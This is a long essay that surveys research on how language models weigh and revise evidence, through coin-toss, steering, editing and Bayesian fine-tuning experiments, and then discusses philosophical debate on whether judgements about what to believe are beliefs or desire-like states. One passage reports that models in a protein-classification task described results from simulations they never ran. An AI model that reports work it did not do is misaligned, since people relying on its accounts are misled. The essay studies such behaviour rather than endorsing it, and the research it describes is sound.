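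The models treated statements partly as testimony and partly as rules. When asked about the next hundred tosses, Llama-3.1-8B repeated the rate it had been told, whatever the sixteen new tosses showed. When asked about the next toss, it revised that rate, giving it the weight of 54 observations. An ideal observer would give an unreliable source less credit from the start and drop the source's figure once the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models tested, only Qwen3-32B did both. When instructed to assume a certain probability, no model revised it in answering about the next hundred tosses. This may be reasonable, since a person who agrees to assume something for a calculation doesn't abandon it after a few surprising tosses.

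### An answer without its evidence

According to Li and colleagues, these models hold an answer without the evidence behind it. They don't keep a running total, as a careful observer might, that would show both what to predict and how much evidence the prediction rests on. On this account, they work out a new estimate from the text each time they answer, and the weight of the belief depends on what they recover from that rereading. Their answer may therefore depend on how the text presents the evidence.

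The best evidence for this comes from interfering with the network as it reads. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which lets the processing at each token use the activations at earlier tokens. Li and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a record of 64 tosses and then blocked everything after the record from attending to the first 48. The record kept only 34% of its effect on the prediction and 29% of its weight. The network had already processed the last 16 tosses with the first 48 in view, so if it had stored a total by then, blocking the first 48 should have made little difference.

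Steering gave a similar result in two models. Li and colleagues added a steering vector to the activations at the end of records of sixteen tosses, which changed the prediction as much as a real difference in the tosses would have. Sixteen new tosses then removed most of the change. At most 12% of it survived in Llama-3.1-8B and at most 24% in Qwen3-8B, while an ordinary record of sixteen tosses kept a little over 40% of its effect. A passage of the same length about a town library left the artificial change in place, so the new evidence removed it, not just the extra text. This makes sense if the models compute each new prediction from the earlier text, which contained no tosses that supported the altered prediction.

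In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the steered answer held up at least as well as a natural one. Most layers of this model carry a running state through the text instead of looking back at every earlier token, which may let an artificial change persist. Li and colleagues could steer only one model of this kind, so they can't tell whether its design explains the difference. Even in this model, they could not give a short record the weight of a long one. When they copied activations from the end of a 64-toss record into an 8-toss record, the short record was worth about 2 observations, compared with 21 for the long one.

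The claim is well supported for the small models and less certain for others. Li and colleagues based seven predictions on the three smallest models and fixed them before testing the next three. Their predictions about what affects the weight of a belief held in five of six cases, but those about how it does so held in only three of the eight cases they could check. They also tested three commercial models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with its reasoning mode switched off, gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 64, whether it saw a record or a summary. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a record about the right weight but undervalued its summary, at 39 to 49. These figures come only from the models' replies, so they can't show whether Gemini keeps something like a running total or is just better at going back over the evidence. They do show that not every language model weighs records and summaries differently.

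### Changing what the parameters store

Developers who want a change that lasts beyond one conversation have to alter the model's parameters. They can directly make a small adjustment that gets the model to give a new answer to a particular question. They can also fine-tune the model on invented documents, such as news stories and encyclopedia entries, written as if the new claim were established fact.

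Suppose a developer edits a model so that it places a museum in Lyon instead of Paris. If the model believed this as a person would, it would also change its answers about which river runs near the museum and how long the train from Marseille takes. According to Li and colleagues' account of earlier work, Roi Cohen and others found in 2024 that edits to a fact fail to carry over to the facts that depend on it. Stewart Slocum and others found in 2025 that how deeply models hold an implanted fact depends on whether it came from a prompt, an edit or fine-tuning. A model's answer that the museum is in Lyon is therefore poor evidence that it believes so.

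Models also hold some facts from ordinary training more firmly than others. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested models on questions they had answered correctly every time, and found that misleading text in the prompt lowered their accuracy less when they also knew related facts. The prompts included the opinions of simulated peers, so the experiment doesn't measure how models respond to neutral evidence.

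Like steering, a direct edit supplies no evidence, so it isn't belief revision. Fine-tuning on invented documents is harder to classify, because the documents contain what would be evidence for a reader, but the training algorithm makes their text more probable whether or not they are credible. Li and colleagues suggest an experiment that would help here. Researchers would train two models to make the same prediction about a coin, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other directly on the target probability, then test whether contrary tosses change both predictions at the same rate. If they did, how a model acquired a stored belief would not affect how it gave the belief up.

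### Training a model to follow Bayes' rule

Developers can also train the way a model updates. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that Linlu Qiu and others had trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The model has to infer how much the user cares about each of these, which stays the same across rounds.

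Qiu and others trained two copies of Gemma-2 9B, a small Google model. One learned to give the user's true choice of flight, and the other learned to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant, which recommends the best flight given the evidence so far and is therefore sometimes wrong. Tsvilodub and colleagues measured how often each model agreed with the ideal assistant. The copy trained to imitate it agreed 84% of the time, and the copy trained on true choices agreed 69%. The original model agreed little more often than the 33% expected from guessing.

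A model can learn to reason better from an ideal assistant's fallible guesses than from the user's actual choices. This is probably because nobody can work out the user's choice in the first round, so training on it rewards the model for an answer the evidence doesn't support, whereas the assistant's recommendation always follows from the text. The comparison favours the copy trained on the assistant's guesses, because it measures agreement with that assistant. But this copy also made more sensible mistakes. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave the option the assistant ranked last an average probability of 17%, compared with 26% for the copy trained on the user's choices.

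Tsvilodub and colleagues then used probes to read an estimate of the user's preferences from the activations of both models, with more accurate results for the imitator. To find out whether the models used these estimates, they overwrote part of the activations with a pattern typical of a user who, for example, strongly dislikes high prices. They scored each model on whether its recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it should. The imitator scored 0.77, while the copy trained on true choices scored 0.52, which is close to chance. This copy therefore seems to have had information about the user that it made little use of. When the researchers fed the decoded estimates into the ideal assistant's own formula for choosing flights, agreement with the assistant rose by 9 points for this copy but by only 2 for the imitator, which supports this interpretation.

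Another experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues bears on whether a model keeps a running estimate or rereads the earlier evidence. When they restricted attention so that the imitator could only pass its conclusions from one round to the next, its agreement with the assistant fell from 84% to 56%. When they restricted it so that the imitator had to gather the evidence from all the rounds at once, agreement fell only to 68%. This fits Li and colleagues' account of a model that rereads, although a model that only reread should have lost less agreement under the second restriction. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that Bayesian training produces usable beliefs but not a genuine Bayesian decision maker.

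The two studies seem to disagree about whether order matters. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that shuffling the early rounds made no significant difference. Li and colleagues gave their three smallest models a list of a hundred coin flips in which the rate of heads changed halfway, and the models' predictions followed the last fifty flips far more closely than the first fifty. One explanation is that the flight models had received special training for their task. Another is that the coin predictions were partly justified. The list didn't specify that the chance of heads was fixed, and someone who notices that the rate has changed has good reason to rely on the recent flips.

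### Better probabilities and better decisions

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B by reward instead of imitation on three tasks with known correct probabilities: predicting an outcome from a table of past cases, forecasting hail, and judging from clinical notes whether a patient has a respiratory infection. In one kind of training, the reward was 1 minus the squared difference between the model's reported probability and the correct one. If the correct probability was 0.8, reporting 0.5 gave a reward of 0.91 and reporting 0.8 gave a reward of 1. In another kind, the reward was for good decisions, such as whether to issue a hail warning given how bad a false alarm or a missed storm would be.

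Rewarding the model for accurate probabilities made its probabilities more accurate in every task. Its decisions improved more when it had just written down its probability and could use it than when it made them in a separate conversation. Rewarding the model for good decisions improved its decisions but did little to improve its probabilities. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to go straight from the evidence to the action, without forming a belief in between.

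This seems to conflict with the flight experiment, in which training on recommendations alone did improve a model's beliefs. Part of the difference may be that Tsvilodub and colleagues read the beliefs from the activations, while Sun and colleagues asked the model for a number. The coin experiment shows that evidence can affect one output of a model and hardly affect another, so the decision-trained model may have had better estimates that didn't show up in its written answers. Nobody has used probes to check, so the shortcut remains a reasonable guess.

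### What happens when a model writes out its reasoning

In the experiments described so far, the models mostly answered at once. Many current models can first write out their working at length, and it becomes part of the text they read. Li and colleagues let three of their models do this before estimating the chance of heads on the next toss. For these models, 64 tosses were then worth 58 to 67 new ones, whether presented as a record or as a summary, compared with 17 to 30 as a record and 16 to 107 as a summary without the working.

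The models' written working shows why. They wrote down the number of heads in the old tosses, added the heads in the new ones, and calculated a proportion from the total. In 183 cases, Qwen3.8-27B miscounted a record in a way that would affect the answer, and in 179 of them its answer followed the miscount. The model was reasoning from the number it had written down rather than from the tosses. When a source had only reported a rate, the models had no old tosses to count, and the improvement was less clear. In some cases they ignored the source once they had new tosses, and in others they combined its figure with the tosses according to how reliable the source had been.

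Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar pattern in two more complicated problems. In the first, a model tries to identify an animal by playing Twenty Questions. Nobody knows exactly how likely a "yes" to "Does it swim?" is for every animal, so the researchers compared the model's probabilities with those that followed from its own judgements about single questions. In the second, ProteinWorld, the model classifies an invented protein by choosing from six experiments. The prompt states all the relevant probabilities, so the correct answer can be calculated.

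Five models answering without reasoning did badly at both. On average, the probability they gave the true answer by the end was more than 30 percentage points lower than that given by an ideal investigator who chose her own questions or experiments. In ProteinWorld, the newer models often picked out the most likely protein but gave it far too much or too little probability. Reasoning almost eliminated the errors in ProteinWorld, and one model, Gemma-4-31B, did as well as the ideal investigator throughout. In Twenty Questions, the same model stayed mostly consistent with its own judgements for up to ten questions.

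A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula, so the practical way to solve it is to run a simulation. The models identified this method but reported results from simulations they had never run. When Filbry and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro execute code, it wrote and ran a simulation and matched the ideal investigator.

The results of Filbry and colleagues largely agree with those of Li and colleagues. Both found that direct answers from open-weight models depart from Bayes' rule and that written reasoning brings them much closer to it. Filbry and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion about whether models can update correctly, and Li and colleagues a pessimistic one, but they disagree mainly about what to count as the model's own updating. A model that answers wrongly at first and correctly after written reasoning is able to update correctly, but its direct answer is still a poor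 guide to what it would conclude by reasoning in writing.

Sun and colleagues' results are a reason not to be too optimistic. Leading models with reasoning switched on made no errors when a table of past cases had at most one feature, but several gave less accurate probabilities as the number of features grew to five. ProteinWorld gives the model the rule that connects the evidence to the answer, but in these tests the model had to find it. The true probability depended only on how many features a case had, which the prompt didn't state. The errors shrank when Sun and colleagues scored the answers by a different rule, under which each combination of features had its own probability. Some of the apparent errors in updating therefore came from a different, and not unreasonable, assumption about the data.

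Text in the prompt also helps a model give consistent answers. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring at least 95% with critics and the same film scoring less, and checked whether a bettor could use the answers to guarantee a profit. When the models answered in separate conversations, the bettor could do so in more than half of the cases for almost every model and kind of inconsistency. When they answered in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in thirty for Gemma-4-31B. The improvement may reflect simple arithmetic, since a model that has already written 0.6 for one outcome can subtract to get 0.4 for the other.

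Smolin and Wilder found that a single hidden number predicts a capable model's answers across many separate prompts. This is compatible with the frequent inconsistencies between conversations, because a hidden number can rank cases well even when the model's probabilities for an event and its opposite don't sum to 1. A model that gives 0.62 to an event in one conversation and 0.41 to its opposite in another would face a sure loss if it bet at those odds, but both answers could come from one credence of about 0.6 with a little noise.

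Filbry and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often kept checking a correct answer for thousands of unnecessary tokens. Such checking would suggest that a person cared a good deal about being right, but in a model it could just as well be a habit left by training that rewarded checking. The coin-toss and protein experiments can't separate these explanations, because the models never had to give up something else they might want in order to be accurate. The experiments do establish that language models are disposed to update their estimates, though a line break can change how much they update.

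## Judgements about what one ought to believe, and how they could move belief

Suppose a marine biologist who has argued for six years that a reef is recovering finishes a new survey and judges that she ought to believe the reef is declining. She hates the conclusion, because she loves the reef and has staked her reputation on its recovery, but by the evening she believes it. Her judgement about what to believe seems to have helped change her mind, whereas a spam filter would have updated without making one. How the judgement could do this depends on whether it is an ordinary belief, as cognitivists think, or at least partly a desire-like state, as expressivists think.

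### The argument from motivation

Expressivists take their model from ethics. If a man says he ought to give to charity but feels no inclination to give when someone holds out a collecting tin, we wonder whether he meant it. Motivational internalists explain our doubt by holding that moral judgements motivate by their nature, without a separate desire to be good. Many philosophers also hold that motivation always requires a desire, a view they trace to David Hume. If both views are right, a moral judgement must be a desire-like state or contain one.

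The biologist's judgement is also about what someone ought to do, though it concerns believing rather than acting, so perhaps the same argument applies. Expressivism also doesn't require any strange facts, which Duval and Côté-Bouchard (2023) count among its main attractions in *The Motivation Problem of Epistemic Expressivists*. The counts and the condition of the reef are facts, but if the counts *justify* a belief, it is harder to say what sort of fact that is. An expressivist can reply that someone who calls the belief justified is taking a stand on what to believe, not reporting a further fact.

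Kappel and Moeller (2014), in *Epistemic Expressivism and the Argument from Motivation*, apply the argument to claims about knowledge. Their first premise is that the judgement that someone knows something is motivating in itself. They add the Humean premise that motivation to act requires a desire-like state. Their last premise is that a full explanation of what "she knows" means must mention the motivating judgement it expresses. They conclude that a claim about knowledge expresses a state that is partly desire-like.

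Kappel and Moeller have in mind a motivation to stop inquiring. If the biologist judges that her assistant knows how much coral is left at the northern site, she won't dive there to check. Belief alone doesn't always have this effect. In a well-known example, a man believes his bank will be open on Saturday, but so much depends on it that he still has good reason to go in and ask. Kappel and Moeller infer that a judgement about knowledge adds something to belief, namely motivation.

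### Plans and procedures

Allan Gibbard and Michael Ridge have each proposed an account of what the desire-like state is. Gibbard takes it to be a contingency plan for what to do or believe in situations that may never arise. To judge that the assistant knows the northern site is in bad shape is to plan to rely on his judgement about the site. To judge that one ought to believe a reef is declining when the counts look like this is to plan to believe it when they do. These plans are more flexible than ordinary ones, because the biologist can plan for situations she knows to be imaginary, or for being in someone else's position with only that person's evidence.

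Ridge thinks the judgement combines an endorsement of certain procedures for deciding what to believe with an ordinary belief that the person's opinion came from those procedures, from ones close enough to them, or from better-informed versions of them. Suppose the biologist endorses counting coral along randomly placed lines, not just where the diving is pleasant. If she also believes that her assistant reached his opinion that way, she judges that he knows. On this account, two biologists who endorse different procedures could agree about everything he did and still disagree about whether he knows.

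We would naturally say that the biologist *believes* she ought to change her mind, and expressivists can agree that her judgement is a belief. Köhler (2017) explains in *Expressivism, Belief, and All That* that many of them use "belief" in a thin sense that covers any state people conventionally express by asserting a suitable declarative sentence. The dispute is therefore about what the judgement does in a person's mind, in particular whether it represents how things are or motivates the person.

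### Strict and loose motivation

Boult and Köhler (2020), in *Epistemic Judgment and Motivation*, distinguish two senses in which a judgement could motivate. Strict motivation is the relation between a desire, intention or plan and the action someone takes because of it, as when the biologist opens her notebook because she intends to check a figure. Loose motivation is a broader causal link between a mental disposition and what it produces, which need not involve an intention. It can't include every such link, though. Someone who shakes with fear when reminded of a trauma has a mental disposition that produces shaking, but no one would call the shaking motivated in the way that judgements are supposed to motivate.

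A judgement could also motivate different things, either actions or beliefs, which gives four combinations:

| What the judgement moves | Strict motivation | Loose motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and intentions | The biologist stops surveying because her judgement gives her a motive to stop | Boult and Köhler leave this combination aside |
| Beliefs and other doxastic attitudes | She adopts the belief because her judgement gives her a motive to adopt it | Her judgement disposes her to have the belief, without any intention to have it |

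Boult and Köhler find a difficulty with each of the three views they examine.

### Why people stop inquiring

Kappel and Moeller hold that the judgement strictly motivates an action, namely ending the inquiry. Boult and Köhler offer a simpler explanation. The biologist set out to discover whether the reef was declining, and she stops when she judges that she knows, just as people stop looking for their keys once they have found them. A goal she already had motivated the whole inquiry. She needs the judgement only to recognise that she has reached that goal, and an ordinary belief could serve the same purpose.

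Kappel and Moeller could object that inquirers sometimes want certainty rather than knowledge, and sometimes settle for a good enough reason. But the explanation requires only that knowledge is one of their goals. An expressivist could also ask why it is a goal, and answer that calling something knowledge already expresses a desire-like state. Boult and Köhler point to another possible answer, based on Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath's argument that people may rely on a claim in acting and in forming further beliefs if and only if they know it. If that is right, anyone who has to act has a reason to want knowledge.

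People also sometimes keep inquiring when they already seem to know the answer. In an example from Jessica Brown, a surgeon knows which of a patient's kidneys is diseased, but she ought to check the records again before she cuts. The example is not decisive, because it is controversial whether the surgeon really knows. The explanation based on goals is more damaging to the argument from motivation, because it accounts for the same behaviour without assuming that the judgement itself contains a motive.

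### Whether anyone can believe at will

Perhaps judging that one ought to believe something moves the belief itself. According to Boult and Köhler, Veli Mitova holds in *Epistemic motivation* (2011) that epistemic judgement and motivation are necessarily connected, so that anyone who makes such a judgement is moved to believe accordingly. She finds it trivial that nobody could be genuinely curious about something but unmoved by all of their judgements about what to believe. By being moved, she means that a person either tries to comply with the judgement or recognizes that it was wrong not to try. Trying suggests strict motivation, as do Gibbard's talk of plans to believe and Ridge's talk of plans for revising beliefs.

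One worry is that people seldom make such judgements. A diver who sees bleached coral believes that it is bleached without considering what she ought to believe. But the biologist did make one, and she might well say that she wishes the results had been different but has to accept what the evidence shows. Boult and Köhler add that even the diver may rely on background judgements about what counts as evidence for what.

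A more serious problem is that strict motivation to believe seems to require that people can directly decide what to believe, a view called doxastic voluntarism. Most philosophers think we can rarely, if ever, do this. If a donor offered the biologist a million dollars to believe that the reef was recovering, she could say that it was, but she couldn't believe it just because she wanted the money. William Alston argued that believing at will is psychologically impossible. Bernard Williams thought the idea was confused, because someone who knew she had acquired a state at will, whether or not it was true, could hardly regard it as representing reality.

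Some philosophers defend a limited voluntarism. Carl Ginet describes a juror who hears equally strong arguments from both sides and decides to believe the witness who would clear the defendant. Even if Ginet is right about the juror, the example does not apply to the biologist, whose evidence points one way.

The first of Mitova's two replies to the problem is that action is no freer than belief in the relevant respect, because we can only act for reasons, just as we can only believe for reasons. Boult and Köhler answer that responding to reasons is not the same as being motivated. The biologist's belief responds to the counts, but it doesn't follow that she formed it because she was motivated to.

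A defender of Mitova could say that doing something intentionally is just doing it for a reason, so believing for a reason would be intentional too. Boult and Köhler reply that doing something intentionally is different from intending to do it. A runner may bend her knees intentionally without a specific intention to do so. Strict motivation, as they define it, involves an intention to do the thing in question, and the biologist does not seem to have formed an intention to believe.

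Mitova's second reply is that we control our beliefs indirectly, for instance by choosing how carefully to look at the evidence. This is true, but looking at the evidence is an action. Indirect control would connect the biologist's judgement with inquiry, so the earlier explanation in terms of goals would apply again.

Boult and Köhler object to the view that judgements strictly motivate beliefs because it depends on a controversial theory of belief, whereas internalism about moral judgement makes no comparable commitment. This is a good reason to look for a view with less controversial assumptions, but it doesn't prove that the original view is false, and they don't claim that it does.

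### A disposition to believe

The view with fewer drawbacks comes from a 2016 thesis by Bob Beddor, who proposes that if a psychologically normal person sincerely judges that she is epistemically obliged to believe something, she will typically be at least somewhat disposed to believe it. This fits the biologist well, since her belief follows her judgement without any act of will, though perhaps slowly and against some resistance. Boult and Köhler turn the proposal into a claim about the nature of the judgement and consider it the most promising of the views they discuss.

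But the proposal does not explain very much. On this account, the biologist's judgement led to her belief because such judgements dispose people to have such beliefs. This is a bit like explaining that a pill makes people sleepy because it tends to make them sleepy.

Boult and Köhler set three conditions for a better explanation. It has to distinguish loose motivation from mere causation, as when a bad memory makes someone shake. It has to distinguish loose motivation from strict motivation, or the problem of voluntarism will return. It also has to show what the two kinds of motivation have in common, since internalists want to say that normative judgements in general motivate people, whether they are about what to do or what to believe.

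Plans organize our intentions. If the biologist plans to dive on Tuesday, she won't intend to be in London that day, and she will intend to charge her torch. Perhaps another state organizes our beliefs in a similar way. Boult and Köhler ask how similar the two are supposed to be. If the state governs beliefs just as plans govern intentions, it seems to motivate strictly. If it governs them in some other way, the comparison with plans doesn't explain how.

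### Control without choice

Kearl (2023), in *Epistemic control without voluntarism*, describes a way of governing belief that may fill the gap, though he isn't writing about expressivism. He notes that we control our actions through our intentions, but we don't usually choose those intentions by means of further intentions. They respond to our reasons for acting. Kearl thinks we control our inferences in a similar way, through conditional beliefs ("if this, then that"), which respond to evidence and which we don't choose either.

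He compares two people who have each drawn 99 black balls from an urn of 100. Tia believes that if the first 99 balls are black, the last one is too, so she expects a black ball. Ham is hit on the head with a hammer, which makes him confident that the last ball is black. They end up with the same confidence, but only Tia has made an inference. She would have reached a different conclusion if she had held a different conditional belief, while Ham's confidence just happened to him.

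The biologist is like Tia. She believes that if coral cover has fallen at all twelve sites, the reef is declining, and this belief leads her from the counts to her conclusion. If she had believed instead that cover always falls after a stormy winter and then recovers, she would have drawn a different conclusion from the same counts. So she has some control over what she concludes, although she never decides to believe it.

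Kearl's model partly meets Boult and Köhler's conditions, because it distinguishes guidance from mere causation without requiring an intention and draws a parallel between guiding thought and guiding action. But it does not obviously help expressivists. Kearl calls conditional beliefs "plans for thinking", which sounds like Gibbard. They are still beliefs, though, and should be based on evidence rather than on what anyone wants. If beliefs can guide the formation of other beliefs, the biologist's judgement could move her without being desire-like.

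### The change of mind as an inference

Duval and Côté-Bouchard develop a cognitivist explanation of this kind. Anyone who believes "the water is warm and the coral is white" will normally also believe "the coral is white". Logicians call the rule behind this an elimination rule, because it removes "and". Duval and Côté-Bouchard suggest that people follow a similar rule that removes "I ought to believe that". In the right conditions, the biologist's belief that she ought to believe the reef is declining causes her to believe that it is.

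Rules like this can form a chain. The biologist might start from the belief that she has sufficient evidence that the reef is declining. If she also thinks that nothing important counts against it, or that a mistake would matter little, she infers that she ought to believe the reef is declining, and then that it is declining. Nothing in the chain is a desire, and psychologists and philosophers already need inference to explain many other things. Duval and Côté-Bouchard therefore think that the challenge to loose motivation is probably fatal for expressivism, because expressivists have to introduce a mysterious kind of motivation to explain what cognitivists can explain with ordinary belief and inference.

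The comparison with "and" makes the rule look slightly more secure than it is. If two claims are true together, each of them must be true, but it can be true that someone ought to believe something false. For example, the biologist's counts might be misleading through bad luck. So the cognitivist still has to explain why people follow the rule. A plausible answer is that what we ought to believe is usually true, which makes the rule reliable though not infallible. The cognitivist, like Beddor, also claims that one state tends to cause another "in the right conditions". But calling the step an inference helps, because we know a fair amount about how inferences work, including how they go wrong.

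### Habits, feelings and further desires

If epistemic judgements contain a desire-like state, expressivists need to say what that state motivates. Duval and Côté-Bouchard consider six answers: beliefs, actions, habits, feelings, further desire-like states, and combinations of these. They largely follow Boult and Köhler on beliefs and actions.

The idea that judgements motivate habits builds on Christos Kyriacou's view that judging a belief justified involves endorsing certain habits of forming beliefs, such as trusting reliable sources. But someone with this habit forms the same beliefs as someone who thinks that whatever reliable sources say is probably true. If we can't simply decide to hold that belief, it is hard to see how we could simply decide to have the habit.

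People can decide to adopt habits of *inquiry*, such as checking a website's reputation before relying on it. This version faces a problem because we often judge a belief justified without knowing which habits produced it. The biologist's neighbour may be quite sure that she is justified in thinking the reef is declining without knowing how anyone counts coral. His judgement can't move him to adopt habits he can't identify.

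The proposal about feelings comes from Gibbard, who describes an "Oops" response. Suppose the biologist accepts that she ought to believe whatever a properly conducted survey shows, and she knows what this one shows. A student asks her whether the reef is declining. She says no out of long habit, and means it. Then she notices what she has said and feels that she has slipped up. Duval and Côté-Bouchard grant that many people have such feelings, but they ask what effect the feeling then has.

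If the feeling is only a sense that something has gone wrong, it can't explain why she ends up with a new belief about the reef rather than about anything else. If it is a sense that she has reasoned badly about the reef, it begins to look like a belief, since it arises from evidence and guides her other beliefs. Gibbard seems to think the feeling only alerts her to a problem, and the original judgement then changes the belief. But in that case the judgement moves belief directly, so the earlier problems still apply.

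That leaves the possibility that the feeling draws her attention to the mistake and her other mental states correct it. Duval and Côté-Bouchard object that those states caused the mistake in the first place. This objection seems too weak, because someone who senses a mistake in a long sum often adds it up again and gets it right, using the same abilities that failed the first time. In the same way, the biologist could look at her counts again and revise her belief to fit the evidence. However, the feeling would then be prompting her to inquire, and a cognitivist could say that it does so only because she already wants the right answer.

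The remaining answers add little. If the judgement motivates another desire-like state, we have to ask what that state motivates. If it motivates several targets at once, the objections to each still apply. Duval and Côté-Bouchard's example of such a combination is a later proposal of Ridge's. Ridge points out that how much evidence is enough can depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. So when the biologist judges that she has enough evidence, she is partly judging that it makes practical sense to form a view now rather than survey for another year. Practical judgements motivate, so this one should move her both to stop surveying and to form a belief. Duval and Côté-Bouchard are tempted to accept the part about surveying, but the part about belief faces the same objections as before.

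### Criticism and praise

Duval and Côté-Bouchard then offer what they consider the best reply for expressivists, which is that endorsing a norm for belief may strictly motivate people to speak. They adapt this idea from Gibbard's early work on morality, in which accepting a norm includes a tendency to avow it in discussion and to respond to what others avow.

Suppose a colleague tells a conference that the reef is recovering, based on photographs from its two healthiest corners. The biologist endorses a norm against choosing sites to suit a conclusion, so she feels moved to stand up and object. If he had used random sites, she might have praised his method. Because speaking is voluntary, the proposal does not require anyone to believe at will. Hugo Mercier has documented that people in many different cultures criticize and praise one another's arguments. The proposal would also let expressivists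 treat moral and epistemic judgements alike.

Duval and Côté-Bouchard then raise an objection to their own suggestion. People correct each other about everything, including whether it rained this morning. A general desire to challenge whatever clashes with what one would have said oneself, together with an ordinary belief that the colleague's argument is bad, would also make the biologist stand up to object. Even cognitivists have to posit some such desire, because believing something isn't enough to make anyone say it. Expressivists therefore have to show what we gain by supposing that the judgement also contains a special motive. Duval and Côté-Bouchard don't know whether expressivists can show this, and think that if they can't, we should reject expressivism about epistemic judgement.

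Even if the proposal succeeds, it explains why the biologist criticizes her colleague but not why she changed her own mind. Expressivists would have found a role for the desire-like state, but they might still need the cognitivist's inference, or something like it, to explain how she came to believe that the reef is declining.

### What other people ought to believe

Judgements about other people create another difficulty for expressivists. In *Are all normative judgements desire-like?*, Gregory sets epistemic judgements aside and discusses judgements about what to do. An egoist who thinks that everyone should look after themselves may judge that a rival ought to take advantage of him, without wanting the rival to do it or being moved to help. Gregory concludes that such judgements involve recognition rather than inclination, and that not all normative judgements are desires.

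His point seems to apply to belief too. The biologist has a retired colleague who has seen only the old surveys, which were all encouraging. She judges that, given what he has seen, he ought to believe the reef is recovering. Her judgement doesn't incline her to believe it herself, because she has seen the new counts. Duval and Côté-Bouchard use the same kind of case to show that judgements about what others ought to believe don't move our own beliefs.

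Gibbard would say that someone who judges what her colleague ought to believe is planning what to believe if she were him and had only his evidence. Gregory doubts that such an everyday judgement is a plan for being someone else, with that person's ignorance and character, because children judge what others ought to do long before they can think about anything so complicated. He adds that we sometimes change our minds about what another person ought to do by asking what we ought to do in their place. If the two judgements were the same state, there would be no step from one to the other.

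Gibbard's answer is more natural for belief than for action, because the obvious way to work out what the retired colleague ought to believe is to consider what his evidence supports. But doing so could just as well produce an ordinary belief about his evidence.

### Beliefs that are also desires

So far, we have treated the biologist's judgement as either a belief or at least partly a desire. Gregory describes a theory, desire-as-belief, on which some judgements are both. It holds that to desire to do something just *is* to believe that one has a reason to do it. On this theory, the biologist's belief that she has a reason to dive on Tuesday is her desire to dive. Her belief that her assistant has a reason to dive is not a desire, because it is about him. So the theory can allow that judgements about ourselves move us without implying that judgements about other people do.

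A more modest version also allows for brute desires, which involve no judgement about reasons. Gregory does not extend it to belief, but if we do, it describes the biologist fairly well. She has a brute longing for the reef to be healthy. She also believes she has a reason to think it is declining, and this belief would itself be a desire to think so.

The extension of desire-as-belief gives her a motive to believe but doesn't explain how that motive changes her mind, so the original problem remains. A desire to believe can lead straight to believing, as a desire to dive can lead straight to diving, only if voluntarism is true. Otherwise, it can at most lead her to do things that might produce the belief, such as going over the figures again.

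### What a desire-like judgement would predict

Expressivists and cognitivists both expect the biologist to end up believing what she judges she ought to believe, so her change of mind, as described, doesn't favor either view. Their predictions differ more clearly when something interferes with the move from judgement to belief.

Suppose that a week after making the judgement, she still catches herself thinking of the reef as recovering. If the judgement contains a desire-like state directed at what she believes, it should lead her to try other ways of changing her belief, such as pinning the graph above her desk or asking a sceptical friend to argue with her. Merely failing to draw a conclusion doesn't give someone a motive to reach it another way. A cognitivist can explain the biologist's efforts by adding a separate desire to know the truth. The best test would therefore be someone who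 makes the judgement but doesn't care about the truth of the matter. The judgement itself is probably supplying the motive if she still takes steps to bring her belief into line with it; otherwise, the biologist's motive probably came from somewhere else.

Desires vary in strength, which is different from confidence. A man can be certain that he ought to exercise and have little desire to do it. If epistemic judgements are partly desire-like, two biologists could have the same evidence and be equally sure that they ought to believe the reef is declining, yet the judgement could have a much stronger effect on one's belief than on the other's. If the change in belief is an inference, the effect should depend on how confident each of them is in the judgement and on her other beliefs. A difference between the biologists would not settle the question, because wishful thinking can disrupt an inference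 as well as compete with a desire. A difference between two people with no stake in the reef would be stronger evidence that the judgements are partly desire-like.

Duval and Côté-Bouchard's proposal about criticism suggests another test. Someone with a general desire to correct people should do so on every subject. If she lets various factual slips pass but cannot keep quiet when a speaker has chosen his sites to suit his conclusion, she seems to have a motive tied to that particular norm. Her objection would be stronger evidence if she agreed with the speaker's conclusion and stood to lose something by objecting.

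The way we assess judgements about what to believe counts against expressivists, whose view predicts that we assess them as we assess desires. Beddor points out in *Noncognitivism and Epistemic Evaluations* that we assess beliefs as justified or unjustified and ask whether they amount to knowledge, but we don't assess desires in this way. A thirsty woman may know *that* she wants a drink, but her wanting it is not a piece of knowledge. Beddor is discussing moral judgements, which we do assess as we assess beliefs, and the same is true of judgements about what to believe. If the biologist had ignored her survey, her assistant could have said that she *knew* she ought to change her mind.

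Beddor's solution is that moral judgements play the same role in the mind as other beliefs, but that people have them entirely in virtue of having certain desire-like states. An expressivist could say the same about epistemic judgements, but those judgements would then behave just as ordinary beliefs do, so none of these tests would distinguish the two views.

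## Whether a language model makes such judgements and acts on them

Suppose a language model starts with a probability of 0.5 that a river is polluted and moves to 0.7 after reading a laboratory report. The user then mentions that the laboratory mixed up its sample bottles. The model writes, "This source is unreliable, so I should lower my estimate." When the user asks for its odds on pollution, it gives even odds. The model's sentence looks like the marine biologist's judgement about her reef, and a lower estimate follows it. But the model might have lowered its estimate directly in response to the news about the bottles, and written the sentence only because people usually explain themselves.

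One candidate for an epistemic judgement in a model is a sentence that the model writes. Another is an internal state, a pattern in the activations that precedes and helps cause a change in what the model does. A third is the general norm that a model states when asked, for example that one should ignore discredited evidence. A model could have one of these without another. It could state the norm and never apply it, or apply it without writing anything down.

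### Changing what the model writes

The obvious way to test whether a model acts on a judgement it has written is to alter the judgement and see whether the answer changes. Written reasoning can affect an answer, since models that count coin tosses in writing use the count even when it is wrong. But a count is a claim about the coin, so this result doesn't show that models also act on written judgements about what to believe.

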